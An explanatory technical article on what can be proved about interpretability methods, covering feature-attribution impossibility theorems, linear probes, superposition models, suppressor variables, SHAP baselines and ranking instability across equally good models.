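# What can be proved about interpretability methods in simplified neural networks, and what carries over to large ones

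## What does it take to prove something about an interpretability method?

Interpretability research tries to work out which parts of an input drove a trained neural network's output, what information the network's internal state contains, and whether the network uses that information. The field has many methods but few guarantees. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects some known failures, including single neurons that spuriously appear to encode a concept and causal methods that produce explanations even for random networks.

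Nobody can prove much about a language model with billions of weights, so theorists work on simpler networks, where they can prove exactly when a method succeeds and when it must fail. How much of this carries over to large networks depends on what the proofs assume.

### Layers, activations and three kinds of method

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a bias vector, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry separately:

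$$h = \sigma(Wx + b).$$

A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of $h$ are the layer's activations, one per neuron, and the number of neurons $d$ is its width. (Language models also have layers of other kinds, such as attention, but those too pass on vectors of activations.)

Training sets a network's weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of training as an architecture, a dataset, a loss that measures error on the data, and a learning rule. The usual rule is gradient descent, which starts from random weights $\theta$ and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the loss's gradient, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. Anyone running this process can record every weight, activation and gradient, but the paper says it is still hard to understand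 because it is complex.

Attribution methods give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital model that predicts disease from X-rays, some of which carry a watermark. To find out whether the model relies on the watermark, a user might compute a score for every pixel and look at the ones the watermark covers. The paper also includes the example of a loan applicant who wants to know whether a better credit score would change a model's decision.

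Probing tests whether a network represents a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. To find out whether a layer represents that a text is in French, a researcher collects French and non-French texts, records the activations $h$ for each, and fits a vector $b$, called a linear probe, so that the inner product $\langle b, h\rangle$ is near 1 for French and near 0 otherwise. "The text is in French" is a feature. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the input alone, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it.

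Feature recovery is the task of finding the directions in activation space that stand for properties of the input, given only a large set of unlabeled activations. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". A good representation of it should reflect that the text concerns tennis, mentions each player, and describes a decisive victory in England. The standard tool for finding these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

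### Four simplified settings

**Linear and deep linear networks.** The simplest model is a weighted sum of its inputs. A deep linear network stacks several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, $f(x) = W_L \cdots W_1 x$. As a function of $x$ this collapses to a single matrix, but the weights multiply one another, so training remains nonlinear. Two weights are enough to see it. Let the output be $w_2 w_1 x$, the target $s x$ with $s > 0$, and the inputs of unit variance. If both weights start equal, small and positive, then under squared error and very small training steps the product $a = w_1 w_2$ obeys

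$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s - a).$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve that takes off sooner when $s$ is larger. Simon and colleagues explain that in bigger networks, if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the starting point is suitable, the problem splits into independent equations of this type, and the network learns the strongest components of the task first. The theorist can therefore describe the full course of training, but has to give up nonlinear functions to do so.

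The **kernel regime** keeps the nonlinearity and takes the width to infinity. In the case of one hidden layer, $d$ neurons feed the output through readout weights of size about $1/\sqrt d$. The gradient for each neuron is multiplied by its readout weight, so a training step moves the neuron by only about $1/\sqrt d$, which goes to zero as the layer widens. The output still changes by order one, because each neuron contributes its shift times its readout weight, about $1/d$, and the $d$ contributions have the same sign.

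Since no individual neuron moves appreciably, the network behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights, a model that is linear in its parameters (though not in $x$). Everything about training then depends on one function of pairs of inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in the infinite-width limit this kernel is deterministic at initialisation and stays constant throughout training. They assumed fully connected layers, Gaussian initial weights and a smooth nonlinearity. With squared error, the trained function has an explicit formula at every time $t$, in which the error along each eigenfunction of the kernel shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The limit has a serious limitation for interpretability, because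 the hidden features remain the random ones the network started with.

The feature-learning regime uses smaller readout weights, about $1/d$, and a higher learning rate to compensate, so the hidden neurons move by an amount that does not vanish with width. With one hidden layer, this gives the mean-field limit, which tracks the distribution of neurons rather than each neuron. For deeper networks, *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) introduced the maximal-update parameterisation, or μP, which scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with width so that every layer changes as much as it can while the activations stay bounded. One can then compute the distribution of activations in each layer at each training step, though rarely as a simple formula.

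Yang and Hu also proved that, among the scalings they considered, every stable infinite-width limit in which training changes the network's function either learns features or follows kernel training, but not both. The proof covers particular nonlinearities and assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with width. In their experiment with Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, the vectors for American cities and states separated into two groups in the feature-learning limit but were essentially random in the kernel limit.

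**Toy superposition models.** These leave out most of the network and model one layer's activations directly. There are $M$ features with values $z_1, \dots, z_M$, at most $k$ of them nonzero on any input, and each has a direction $a_i$ in a space of only $d < M$ dimensions:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i a_i = Az.$$

So many directions cannot all be perpendicular. If they have unit length, reading feature $i$ along its own direction returns $z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\langle a_i, a_j\rangle$, where the second term is interference. Because the researcher has chosen the features and how often they occur, they can calculate the error of any decoder and check a recovered direction against the true one. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress that in practice a trained network comes with no list of its features. The linear representation hypothesis is that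 real activations have the form $Az$. Garg and colleagues distinguish it from linear accessibility, the stronger claim that a linear map can also read each $z_i$ back.

### The five parts of a theorem

A theorem about an interpretability method has to specify the class of networks, the data distribution, the method, the criterion for success, and whether the claim holds in the worst case, on average, or only in at least one case.

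The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues has all five. The class is any set of models that contains certain piecewise-linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do. The data enter through a baseline, which is a reference distribution (or a single reference input, such as an all-black image) that must put some weight away from the input under study. The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties: the scores sum to the gap between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular. Success means using the score alone to distinguish two candidate behaviours more reliably than by guessing, such as whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The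 reach is the worst case over models. The impossibility does not hold if the class is restricted to linear models.

Other results fill in the five parts differently. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) studies probes on random, untrained networks. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) studies the same toy model as Garg and colleagues.

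| Result | Networks | Data | Method | Success | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutluozen and colleagues | Random feature maps, wide enough | Inputs whose underlying factors are smooth enough for the map's kernel | Linear probe | Small mean squared error | Average over inputs, with high probability over the random features |
| Garg and colleagues | Activations $Az$, with directions free to choose | All inputs with at most $k$ active features | Any linear decoder | Every feature read to within $\varepsilon$ | Worst case over inputs; suitable directions exist |
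| Vompa | Activations $Az$, with random directions | One set of up to $k$ active features, fixed in advance | Inner product with each feature's own direction | Every feature read to within $\varepsilon$ | High probability |
| Peng and colleagues | Activations $Az$, with well-behaved directions | Sparse features that occur in rich combinations | Exact, efficient sparse decomposition | Correct features and directions, up to reordering | Every such decomposition |

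The last column is the easiest to overlook. Garg and colleagues found that a width of order $k^2 \log M$ is enough, while Vompa found that order $k \log M is enough. These results are compatible because the first width lets a single set of directions work for every combination of $k$ features, while the second makes random directions very likely to work for one combination chosen beforehand. Neither bound implies that training finds such directions.

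Whether to ask for an average-case or a worst-case result depends on the purpose. Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to prioritize accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. That seems reasonable for predicting test error. Someone checking a network for rare but dangerous behaviour has more reason to want a worst-case bound.

### Decoding, identification and use

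Much confusion about interpretability results comes from conflating three claims about a feature: that some decoder can read its value from the activations, that the data uniquely determine its direction, and that the network relies on it.

A probe can decode a variable from a representation even when that variable has no effect on the network's output. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, one holding $z_1$ and the other $z_2$, and the output depends only on $z_1$. A probe can read $z_2$ perfectly, but changing $z_2$ doesn't change the output. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states this formally as an existence result about classifier representations.

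Identification is a different matter again. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$Az = (AR)(R^{-1}z),$$

so the same activations fit endlessly many lists of directions, each with its own feature values. A researcher with labelled French texts can fit a probe regardless. A researcher with only activations needs some further assumption to choose among the lists, and sparsity is the usual one, since most choices of $R$ turn a few active features into many. Identifiability means that the available data admit only one explanation, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. Even with sparsity it can fail: if two features always occur together, as Peng and colleagues note, nothing in the data can separate them.

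Evidence that a model uses a feature comes from intervening on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, into SAE features. They then deleted groups of features while the model, instructed to deceive, judged statements true or false. Deleting features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model's own sensitivity changed 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features. Deleting features that ranked high on both changed up to 27%. The 27% is not very surprising, since the researchers picked those features partly because the output was sensitive to them. The 6% is more informative, because the probe relies heavily on those features.

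*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds the mismatch in the other direction too, in vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of certain image patches with those from another picture changes the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from those patches. In the final layer, probes recover the count well from such patches, but replacing their activations no longer changes the model's answer.

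Interventions also support only limited conclusions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If its activations predict refusal, researchers may conclude that refusal can be decoded from them. If editing those activations changes refusal, researchers may conclude that the edit matters on the prompts tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an experiment can show that a component matters without revealing what it does. For instance, when researchers delete an attention head, later components partly compensate, so the measured effect combines the loss of the head with that compensation.

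### How results carry over to other networks

One network on which a method gives the wrong answer is enough to disprove the claim that the method works on every network in a class containing it. The counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues are piecewise linear, and large enough ReLU networks can reproduce any piecewise-linear function, so adding layers or neurons will not make a universal guarantee true. But we can't tell from a counterexample how often such networks arise, and training may never produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that structure in the data or the learning algorithm might help in practice, so they also tested trained networks.

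Guarantees, by contrast, hold for every network that meets their assumptions, so they carry over to narrower classes of networks but not to wider ones. If an assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the proof no longer supports it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that language models have the features it assumes. They therefore derived predictions that should hold if the features exist, and tested them. Passing these tests makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it.

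The meaning of "contains" matters here. ReLU networks can compute any linear function, since $x = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so a method that uses only a function's inputs and outputs and misreads a linear function also misreads a ReLU network that computes it. Results about how deep linear networks train do not carry over in this way, because ReLU networks have different training dynamics. An infinite-width limit contains no finite networks, so applying even a counterexample from that limit to finite networks requires an argument that the method's output on wide finite networks approaches its output in the limit, and preferably a bound on how wide is wide enough. Average-case results also depend on the distribution over networks or inputs that defines the average, so a result for random weights may not hold after training.

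Some negative results are guarantees of failure rather than counterexamples. Garg and colleagues also proved that below a width nearly quadratic in $k$, every choice of directions and linear decoder fails on some input. This lower bound holds only under its assumptions, so it doesn't rule out a narrower layer in a network where one linear map never has to read all combinations of $k$ features.

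## Do attribution methods give the right answer in a linear model?

If attribution methods work for any model, they should work for linear models, which the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover. In $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the weight $w_j$ is the change in output per unit of feature $j$, at every input. The standard methods all recover these weights in some form. But when the input features are correlated, it is no longer obvious that the weights are what the user wanted to know.

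### Five methods on one function

| Method | Score for feature $j$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | $w_j$ |
| LIME | roughly proportional to $w_j$ |
| Gradient times input | $w_j x_j$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$ |
| SHAP (marginal version) | $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ |

LIME samples points near the input and fits a linear model to the outputs of $f$ at those points. Since $f$ is linear, the fit returns the slopes of $f$. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, cite a proof of this for Gaussian sampling.

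For Integrated Gradients, the user chooses a baseline input $x'$. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, then multiplies each coordinate of that average by the change in the input, $x_j - x'_j$. In a linear model the gradient is constant, so coordinate $j$ of the average is $w_j$.

SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It starts from the average output, reveals the features of $x$ one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes when feature $j$ is revealed. It then averages that change over every possible order. The marginal version fills in the unrevealed features with values drawn from the data, ignoring any correlation with the revealed ones. In a linear model, revealing $x_j$ then changes the expected output by $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ in every order, so this is also the SHAP value of feature $j$.

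Gradient times input is therefore Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, and SHAP is Integrated Gradients with the average input as the baseline. If every feature has mean zero, all three give the same attributions.

Using a different baseline can change even the sign of a feature's attribution. Suppose a lender's credit score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000 where the average is $50,000. With a baseline of zero, income contributes +80 points. With the average applicant as the baseline, it contributes −20. Both numbers are correct, because the first is relative to someone with no income and the second to someone with an average income.

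In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method depends on choices of this kind and that studies should report them. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In a linear model, these three methods disagree only because of the baseline.

### A useful feature with no information about the class

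Suppose a classifier has to separate two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, with means $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. In both classes the noise has unit variance in each feature and a correlation of 0.8 between them:

$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2, \qquad \mathrm{Corr}(n_1, n_2) = 0.8.$$

The second feature has the same distribution in both classes, so it cannot predict the class on its own. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_1$ is correct unless the noise pushes $x_1$ across zero, so its accuracy is $\Phi(1) \approx 84\%$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

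But $x_2$ is a reading of the noise, and $0.8x_2$ is the best guess it offers about the noise in $x_1$. Subtracting that guess gives

$$x_1 - 0.8x_2 = y + (n_1 - 0.8n_2).$$

The remaining noise has variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so its standard deviation is 0.6 and accuracy rises to $\Phi(1/0.6) \approx 95\%$. No classifier does better, because the optimal weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which has direction $(1, -0.8)$. Here $\Sigma$ is the noise covariance and $\mu_\pm$ are the class means.

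Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues give an example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). One channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights. A surgeon who used those weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

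Keeping only the top-ranked features does not help. In another of their examples, the optimal weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the channel with no signal gets twice the weight of the channel with signal.

Wilming and colleagues derived the results of a range of methods for the optimal classifier on this kind of problem, with general variances and correlation. The results below are for the suppressor, using the numbers above and weights $(1, -0.8)$.

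| Method | What it measures | Result for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, LIME | Slope of the output | $-0.8$ (LIME: proportional to it) |
| Integrated Gradients | Slope times distance from the baseline | $-0.8(x_2 - x'_2)$ |
| Marginal SHAP, partial dependence | Output with the other feature averaged out | $-0.8x_2$ |
| Conditional SHAP | As SHAP, but missing features follow the data's correlations | $0.32\,\mathbb{E}[n_1 \mid x_1] - 0.4x_2$ |
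| Pixel flipping | Extra squared error when its weight becomes zero | 0.64 |
| Permutation importance | Extra squared error after shuffling $x_2$ | 1.28 |
| Counterfactual | Nearest input on the decision boundary | Moves $x_2$ by 0.8 per unit of $x_1$ |
| Shapley values of $R^2$, retraining on each subset | Share of variance explained | Not zero |
| Shapley values of $R^2$, one model throughout | Share of variance explained | 0 |
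| M-plot, FIRM | How the average output varies with $x_2$ | 0 |
| Pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Covariance-based correction of the weights | 0 |

(Their printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared terms that do not follow from the definition. The table has the correct version, which is zero only when $x_2$ happens to equal its baseline value.)

Surprisingly, conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ a nonzero attribution even though it takes the correlation into account. If one knows only $x_2$, the expected value of $x_1$ is $0.8x_2$, so the expected output is $0.8x_2 - 0.8x_2 = 0$. M-plots and FIRM use only this expectation, so they report zero. SHAP also counts what $x_2$ adds once $x_1$ is known, which is not zero. If $x_1 = 0.5$, for example, a high $x_2$ suggests that noise pushed $x_1$ up and that the class is $-1$. *cc-Shapley* (2026) identifies this as collider bias.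 The class and the noise both affect $x_1$, so fixing $x_1$ makes them dependent even though they are independent overall.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. The weights are a filter, a recipe for extracting the signal from the features. A pattern describes how strongly the signal shows up in each feature. To get from one to the other, multiply the weights by the covariance of the data. The difference between the classes adds 1 to the variance of $x_1$, so

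$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which points in the direction $(1, 0)$, as it should.

The method works because $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance of each feature with the model's output. For a model with several outputs $\hat s = W^\top x$, with everything centred at zero, Haufe and colleagues look for a matrix $A$ such that $x = A\hat s + \varepsilon$, where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat s$. Multiplying both sides by $\hat s^\top$ and taking expectations gives $\Sigma_x W = A\Sigma_{\hat s}$, so the only solution is

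$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

If the features are uncorrelated and there is one output, each feature's entry in the pattern is proportional to its weight times its variance. The weights then directly show which features matter. Haufe and colleagues say that brain recordings hardly ever meet this condition.

The zero for $x_2$ depends on the model being optimal. The worse classifier $f(x) = x_1$ ignores $x_2$, but its pattern is $(2, 0.8)$, so $x_2$ gets a positive score even though it carries no class information. M-plots and FIRM have the same problem because the average of $x_1$ varies with $x_2$.

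A simple fix is to compute the covariance of each feature with the true label $y$ instead of the model's output. For a least-squares fit, the two covariances are identical because the residuals are uncorrelated with the inputs. But the pattern can then be computed from the data without the model.

### Should an attribution explain the model or the world?

A non-zero SHAP score for the suppressor is defensible because the model does use $x_2$. Removing $x_2$ lowers accuracy from 95% to 84%, and predicting how the model will respond to a change in $x_2$ requires knowing its coefficient of $-0.8$.

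*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) shows how attribution can go wrong when it follows the data rather than the model. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree with probability 0.9. For the input $(1, 1)$, conditional SHAP gives 0.3 to $x_1$ and 0.2 to $x_2$, because $x_2$ is evidence about $x_1$. Marginal SHAP gives $x_2$ zero, which is correct for this model.

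Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of correlated features that lie far from the training data, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates. This is harmless in a linear model, where the same formula holds everywhere, but it can matter a great deal in a nonlinear one.

But people rarely read an attribution as a statement about the model alone, as the defender does. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) imagine a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it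 is statistically dependent on the target.

The same ambiguity applies to the watermarked X-rays from the previous section. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a watermark can get a high score because the model uses it to cancel unwanted variation, even if the watermark doesn't predict the disease. Such a model isn't relying on a shortcut and won't necessarily do worse on images without watermarks, but attribution scores alone can't distinguish it from one that is. People who use attributions to choose an intervention may also pick a suppressor, and changing it does nothing to the target.

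The proposed criterion is too strict as a general definition of importance, although a scientist looking for causes of a disease can reasonably ignore how the model works. Let $y$ be 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ. Each coin is independent of $y$, so the criterion rules out both, yet together they determine $y$ completely. The suppressor is a milder case, since it is informative only in combination with $x_1$.

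Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the application. They found that one version worked better for credit risk modelling and the other for biological discovery. That seems right, but neither version gives the suppressor a score of zero, so choosing between them does not settle this dispute. In a linear model it is easy to report both a feature's weight and its covariance with the label, and a large weight with a covariance near zero indicates a suppressor.

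### When equally good models disagree

The suppressor problem has a single best model. Other datasets leave the choice almost open. Let $y = x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the features have unit variance and correlation $\rho$. Changing the weights from $(1, 1)$ to $(1+\delta, 1-\delta)$ adds only

$$\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - x_2)^2] = 2\delta^2(1-\rho)$$

to the mean squared error. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.3$ that is 0.0018. So the weights $(1.3, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, 1.3)$ predict equally well, and almost as well as the best model, but a correct attribution puts $x_1$ first for one and $x_2$ first for the other.

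Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, such as its average absolute SHAP value. They ask for a ranking of the features that is:

- **faithful**: it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$;
- **stable**: it is the same ranking for every model;
- **complete**: it decides every pair (this has nothing to do with scores summing to the output).

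A model class has the Rashomon property if, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some model in the class scores $j$ above $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. For such a class, no ranking has all three properties.

The proof uses such a pair of features. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because the ranking is also stable, it puts $j$ above $k$ for every model, including the one that scores $k$ higher. The ranking is therefore not faithful to that model.

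Faithfulness as defined already forces a decision on any pair with unequal scores, so it conflicts with stability even without completeness. Allowing ties resolves the conflict only if faithfulness means never contradicting a model's order, rather than always reproducing it.

The result therefore depends on the Rashomon property. Caraker and colleagues prove this property for features that are interchangeable in the data, provided that swapping two inputs of a model gives another model in the class. The swap exchanges the two features' scores and leaves the expected loss unchanged. For linear models, they also prove the property from the flat direction in the loss computed above.

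Least squares can produce both models when it is fitted to different samples. On a fixed dataset it has only one solution, unless the features are perfectly collinear, so refitting gives the same weights. With $n$ examples and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two estimated weights has variance of about $2\sigma^2/(n(1-\rho))$. Suppose the true weights are 1.2 and 0.8, $\rho = 0.99$, $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 1000$. The standard deviation is then 0.45, larger than the gap of 0.4 between the true weights, and nearly one sample in five puts the features in the wrong order. More data makes this less likely, unless the true weights are equal, in which case there is no right order.

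The abstract's claim that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is therefore too strong. This happens only when the features are also about equally important, as the paper's experiments confirm. Three correlated pairs in Lending Club loan data kept their order in every retraining, but two measurements of tumour size in a breast cancer dataset, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places 48% of the time. In 68% of 77 public datasets, at least one correlated pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the 20 boosted-tree models trained on that dataset.

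Caraker and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The central theorem's only hypothesis is the Rashomon property, and the formalisation also covers the Gaussian linear case. The full development has 305 theorems and 16 axioms. Some of the axioms are idealised formulas for how often boosted trees split on each feature. Lean checks what follows from these formulas, but not whether they describe real trees accurately. One axiom makes importance proportional to the number of splits, but in the experiments the constant of proportionality varied by 35% to 66%. The formalisation exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. An extension to neural networks in the kernel regime remains a conjecture.

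The proposed remedy is to train $M$ models independently and average their importance scores. This divides the variance of each score by $M$ and gives interchangeable features nearly equal averages. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of reversals within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. The two tumour measurements still swapped order 29.8% of the time with 25 models and stopped only with 50. Averages tie exactly only if each feature in a group dominates the same number of models, so in practice one needs a significance test to decide which near-ties to report as ties.

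Averaging takes $M$ times as much training and discards the order of features within each group. Five interchangeable features have 120 possible orders, so discarding their order loses 6.9 bits. Conditional SHAP does not avoid this loss, since the theorem still applies when the features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles.

The averaged scores also may not describe the model in use. For linear models with a common baseline, averaging the signed SHAP scores gives exactly the scores of a model with the averaged weights. Caraker and colleagues accept that debugging a deployed model requires that model's own scores, with a warning about instability. But they recommend the averaged ranking for notices that tell loan applicants why they were refused. That is debatable, because a single model refused the applicant, and it may have relied on income alone even if the averaged ranking places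 income and debt equally.

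## What can an attribution prove about a nonlinear model?

In a linear model each feature has the same slope everywhere, so a score that compares an input with a distant baseline also describes what happens close to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for nonlinear models, without further assumptions, such a score guarantees nothing about how the model behaves near the input. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) found similar failures for other kinds of explanation and identified assumptions that prevent them.

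### Two axioms

The theorem requires two properties of a method, completeness and linearity. Let $\phi_j(f,x)$ be the score of feature $j$ for model $f$ at input $x$, and let $X$ be a random draw from the baseline. Completeness is the condition

$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Linearity means that in a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, feature $j$ gets the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model.

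Together the axioms leave no freedom on such sums. A one-feature model has only one score, and completeness fixes it, so

$$\phi_j(f,x) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

Integrated Gradients and SHAP therefore agree on every such sum if they use the same baseline and the functions $f_j$ satisfy a mild smoothness condition. The formula subtracts the average value of $f_j$ over the baseline from its value at the input. It does not include the slope of $f_j$ at $x_j$, and the proof of the impossibility theorem uses this fact.

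Some other methods start from different rules, such as conserving the total score from layer to layer or making the scores sum to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey show that each of these two rules implies completeness, so a method built on either one falls under the theorem if it is also linear.

### Nine models, three scores

Take a model with one feature, an input $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. The user wants to know how the output changes as the feature varies between 0.8 and 1.2. Integrated Gradients returns $f(1) - f(0)$.

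1. Fix the behaviour near the input. Let $f(t) = t$ between 0.8 and 1.2, so the output rises and $f(1) = 1$.
2. Choose a score, say 0. This requires $f(0) = 1$.
3. Join the point $(0, 1)$ to $(0.8, 0.8)$ with a straight line, which has slope $-0.25$. Beyond 1.2, keep the function constant.

The average gradient from 0 to 1 is then $0.8 \times (-0.25) + 0.2 \times 1 = 0$, as intended. The same construction works for a falling function, $f(t) = 2 - t$ between 0.8 and 1.2. The line has to run from $(0,1)$ to $(0.8, 1.2)$, so its slope is $+0.25$, and the score is again 0. Other scores can be produced the same way, and the table gives the slope needed between 0 and 0.8.

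| Behaviour between 0.8 and 1.2 | Score $-0.6$ | Score 0 | Score $+0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with slope 1 | $-1$ | $-0.25$ | $0.5$ |
| Flat | $-0.75$ | $0$ | $0.75$ |
| Falls with slope $-1$ | $-0.5$ | $0.25$ | $1$ |

A user who sees a score of $+0.6$ cannot tell whether increasing the feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Knowing the prediction doesn't help, because all nine models output 1 at the input. Knowing that the model is never steeper than 1 wouldn't help either, because this is true of all nine.

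The general proof follows the same steps. Suppose the model depends only on feature $j$ and behaves in any chosen way within a radius $r$ of $x_j$. On a side where the baseline has some weight beyond that radius, the model continues as a straight line of slope $s$. The baseline average changes linearly with $s$, at a nonzero rate, so we can choose $s$ to produce any score. The model class must contain the resulting function, which is why the theorem requires the class to include piecewise-linear functions.

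Suppose now that a user has some rule for turning scores into answers, possibly with coin flips. Let its specificity be the lowest probability of answering "rises" across all models that rise, and its sensitivity the lowest probability of answering "falls" across all models that fall. Choose a rising and a falling model with the same score. The rule answers "falls" with the same probability $h$ for both, so specificity is at most $1 - h$ and sensitivity at most $h$:

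$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip that ignores the model achieves exactly 1. This is what "no better than random guessing" means in the theorem.

### Which questions are affected?

The argument works for any two behaviours that the class can produce near the input, so it covers the earlier questions about credit scores and watermarks. A proof for groups of features works the same way. Using a smaller neighbourhood makes no difference, because the baseline is still outside it.

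The theorem does not cover conditional SHAP, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it. It also does not cover gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) or LIME, because they are not complete. It assumes that features are continuous, or at least have more than a few possible values, so it does not apply to a word that is either present or masked.

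If a set of models shares a limit on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient can change, then for a small enough radius the gradient at $x$ shows with certainty whether the output is nearly constant or changes noticeably within that radius. Bilodeau and colleagues state this result with one radius for every differentiable model, but the radius in their proof depends on the model. Without the curvature limit, no single radius works for every model, because for any fixed radius some function is flat at $x$ and climbs steeply just beside it.

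They also have an average-case result. For models $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they conclude that a complete and linear method gets the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof leaves out the baseline's mean, so it works only when that mean is zero. With $n = 2$, the error rate is 31% for a baseline split evenly between $-0.8$ and $0.8$, but 2% for a baseline fixed at 0.8.

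### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on enough nearby inputs to complete it. For example, the task might be to determine whether the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ anywhere as a feature increases by up to $r$, or never rises at all. If the model is $L$-Lipschitz, its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, so a rise of $\varepsilon$ at one point stays positive within a distance $\varepsilon/L$ of it. The user can therefore test random values in the interval and answer "yes" if the output at any of them is above its starting value. This test never reports a rise that isn't there, and its probability of missing a rise of at least $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially with the number of queries.

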